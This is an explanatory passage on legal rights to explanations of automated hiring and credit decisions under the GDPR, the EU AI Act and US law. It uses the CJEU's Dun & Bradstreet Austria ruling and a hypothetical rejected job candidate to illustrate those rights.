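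### What the explanation has to contain

The leading judgment on the content of an explanation arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it gave her suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

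The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this gives them a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result in their case. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that they can understand which of their data the company used. The company must explain even a complex model, but neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise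 and easy to understand.

The judges added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This strongly supports counterfactuals, but it doesn't make every counterfactual sufficient. If Ana's employer told her only about the commute, she would not learn that the software also used her skills, experience and employment gap.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Swedish letters described earlier would be hard to defend under this requirement, because they presented factors from one part of the process as reasons for the whole decision. An employer that forwards a language model's rationale takes a similar risk unless it can show that the rationale describes how the model reached the score.

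Some national courts had required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases, and that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Ana would then learn that a month's gap lowers her score by 0.05, but not that the software had recorded ten months. Such an answer now looks insufficient, since the CJEU included the result of the individual decision in the right to an explanation.

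Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. The CJEU held that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU found that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

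This procedure suits candidate rankings. If Ana doubts that she ranked twelfth out of 60, the employer need not send her the other 59 applications, but a court can inspect the closed list.

### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

If a recruiter seriously reviews each application, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the right to an explanation that depends on it may not apply either. Ana could still ask for her personal data. The CJEU treated CK's credit profile as data CK could access, so by the same reasoning Ana could ask for her score.

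Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover more of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The person must also consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation owes her this explanation, so an employer using the system can't simply refer her to the system's supplier.

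In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that lawmakers deliberately made this right broader than Article 22. In their view, it covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the decision, even if a human makes it. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so Ana would rely on the GDPR if nobody reviewed her application.

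The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also includes systems that authorities use to decide who may receive essential public support, which could cover some profiling tools. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, an employer can't avoid Article 86 by arguing that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, the high-risk duties for recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same date for employment systems. Many guides still give the outdated start date of August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred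 a fixed date, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The new regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the high-risk duties and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't on the list of postponed provisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the classification rules don't apply until December 2027. Between those dates, a candidate could argue that she has the right, and an employer could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk.

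The amended Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. This provision refers to the whole Act, so an employer with an old, unchanged system might claim that Article 86 never applies to it. Suppliers that regularly switch to new language models may find this argument hard to use. For systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

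| Rule | Who owes it | What the person or organisation gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation controlling the data | Candidate: information about automated decisions, their logic and their consequences, without having to ask | Now |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation controlling the data | Candidate: on request, a copy of her data and an explanation of an automated decision | Now |
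| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation controlling the data | Candidate: human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier | Employer: information needed to interpret the system's output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Employer | Candidate: notice that the employer uses a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Employer | Candidate: on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; effect before December 2027 unclear |

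Given this uncertainty, an employer would be wise to answer Article 86 requests now, because it already needs most of the same information to answer GDPR requests.

### Do technical explanations satisfy the law?

Górski argues that an organisation can formally comply with these rules and still leave people no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Methods such as SHAP and LIME mainly help developers improve a model, and the weights and contributions they produce are of little use to ordinary readers. General weights can also mislead. For example, income might carry half the weight in a credit model overall, but credit history might decide one applicant's case.

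Górski wants organisations to justify their decisions instead. He draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but a judge who relies on an expert can't just report that the expert has decided. Similarly, Górski expects a bank that uses a credit score to set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and the argument that connects them to the decision. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency's model wording, discussed earlier, has this form.

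He criticises raw weights, and the CJEU also rejected formulas as explanations. The comparison with a judge is less convincing when no human decided. A judge can defend a conclusion she reached, but nobody at Ana's employer considered Ana's application. If an employee wrote a persuasive justification afterwards, the letter could give reasons that had nothing to do with the rejection. The court rules that out by requiring a description of the principles "actually applied". The employer therefore needs to describe the calculation correctly and give a reason for using it.

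Other researchers share some of Górski's doubts. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts who examined technical explanations found them hard to understand and incomplete. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared several areas of European law and found that each sets different requirements for explanations. Existing methods don't fully meet these requirements, they concluded, especially those concerning an explanation's correctness and certainty. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic and calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different.

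Some work tries to make existing explanation methods more useful. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) turned the Act's provisions into criteria and scored methods against them. Faithful and robust methods repeatedly ranked near the top. But the paper warns that a high score doesn't guarantee compliance, which also depends on how the developer sets up the method and on measures such as human oversight and documentation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that present explanations of individual decisions in an accessible form, and suggests they could help suppliers comply with Article 13 and employers with Article 86.

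These proposals improve how an organisation communicates an explanation, but they don't provide the justification Górski demands. Ana could learn from a perfectly clear card that her employment gap lowered her score, yet still not know why the gap should matter for the job.

### Check Ana's notice

The employer told Ana in its notice that software scored her application and no recruiter read it. If she applied in the EU, the employer has therefore described a solely automated decision, and it needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to make that decision lawful, however well it explains the decision. It would struggle to argue that automation was necessary to deal with 60 applications, since a recruiter could have read them in a few days. The table covers the case where the employer can rely on Ana's explicit consent.

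| Requirement | What the notice provides | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the decision was automated | States this in the first paragraph | Also say so when candidates apply |
| Identify the data used | Gives four facts with their values | Add her answers to the formal requirements |
| Describe the procedure actually applied | Gives the score, the threshold and what the score estimates | Say how the software combines the facts |
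| Explain the result clearly | Gives contributions in points and four possible changes | Test the wording with job seekers |
| State the significance and consequences | Says there will be no interview and that the result covers one vacancy | Say whether the employer will keep or reuse the score |
| Provide human intervention | Lets her ask a recruiter to read the application | Say that the recruiter can invite her whatever her score |
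| Let her give her view and contest the decision | Lets her correct the facts | Also let her dispute how the employer used them |
| Provide a copy of her data | Shows only the data behind the score | Tell her how to request the rest |
| Explain the AI system's role (AI Act) | States that software scored her and a fixed threshold decided | Nothing |

The most important thing missing is a recruiter who can overrule the threshold. The notice promises that an employee will correct wrong facts and invite Ana if her new score reaches 40. That helps if the data are wrong, but the decision would still be automated. If Ana's facts are correct and she thinks a ten-month gap shouldn't count against her, she needs someone who can consider that argument and invite her despite her score.

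The deadline also needs more careful wording. The employer can ask for corrections by 28 March because it has interviews to schedule, but the GDPR articles on access and contesting decisions contain no such deadline. The employer could add this paragraph:

> The software gives each of the four facts a fixed weight, adds them up and converts the result into a score. If you ask a recruiter to read your application, they can invite you even if your score stays below 40. You can also tell us why you think a fact should not count against you. The 28 March date applies only to this round of interviews. After that, you can still contest the decision or ask for a copy of your data, including your answers to the formal requirements.

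Official European guidelines, which Górski cites, recommend that organisations also say why they consider each category of data relevant. The notice does this only for skills, which the job needs. The employer could truthfully say that the employment gap helped predict recruiters' past choices, but that is a poor reason to reject someone. If the employer can't give a better reason, it should reconsider the feature rather than reword the explanation.

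### Notice and explanation in the United States

American rules differ in whether they give candidates advance notice, their data or reasons for an individual result. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify candidates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The notice must describe the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. Ana could learn from it that the software considers employment gaps, but the law wouldn't entitle her to know her score of 37.8 or the threshold of 40.

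Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required organisations to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and let them correct their data and appeal. The state re-enacted the law in May 2026 as SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Employers need to work from the new text, because guides to the 2024 version describe duties that never came into force in that form.

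California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use software to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions such as hiring. These businesses must notify people beforehand and, on request, give them information about the system's logic and the outcome in their case. They must comply by 1 January 2027. Separate state civil rights rules cover discrimination by automated hiring systems and record-keeping.

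The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a much older federal law, could also apply. It regulates "consumer reports", which include many background checks. Job seekers have sued Eightfold, a supplier of hiring software, arguing that its candidate scores are consumer reports. If courts agree, an employer would have to give a candidate a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and the supplier would have to investigate errors she disputes. Ana could then challenge a missing contract before she lost the interview. But the Act's duties mainly concern a report's contents and accuracy, so she might still not learn how her ten-month gap lowered her score.
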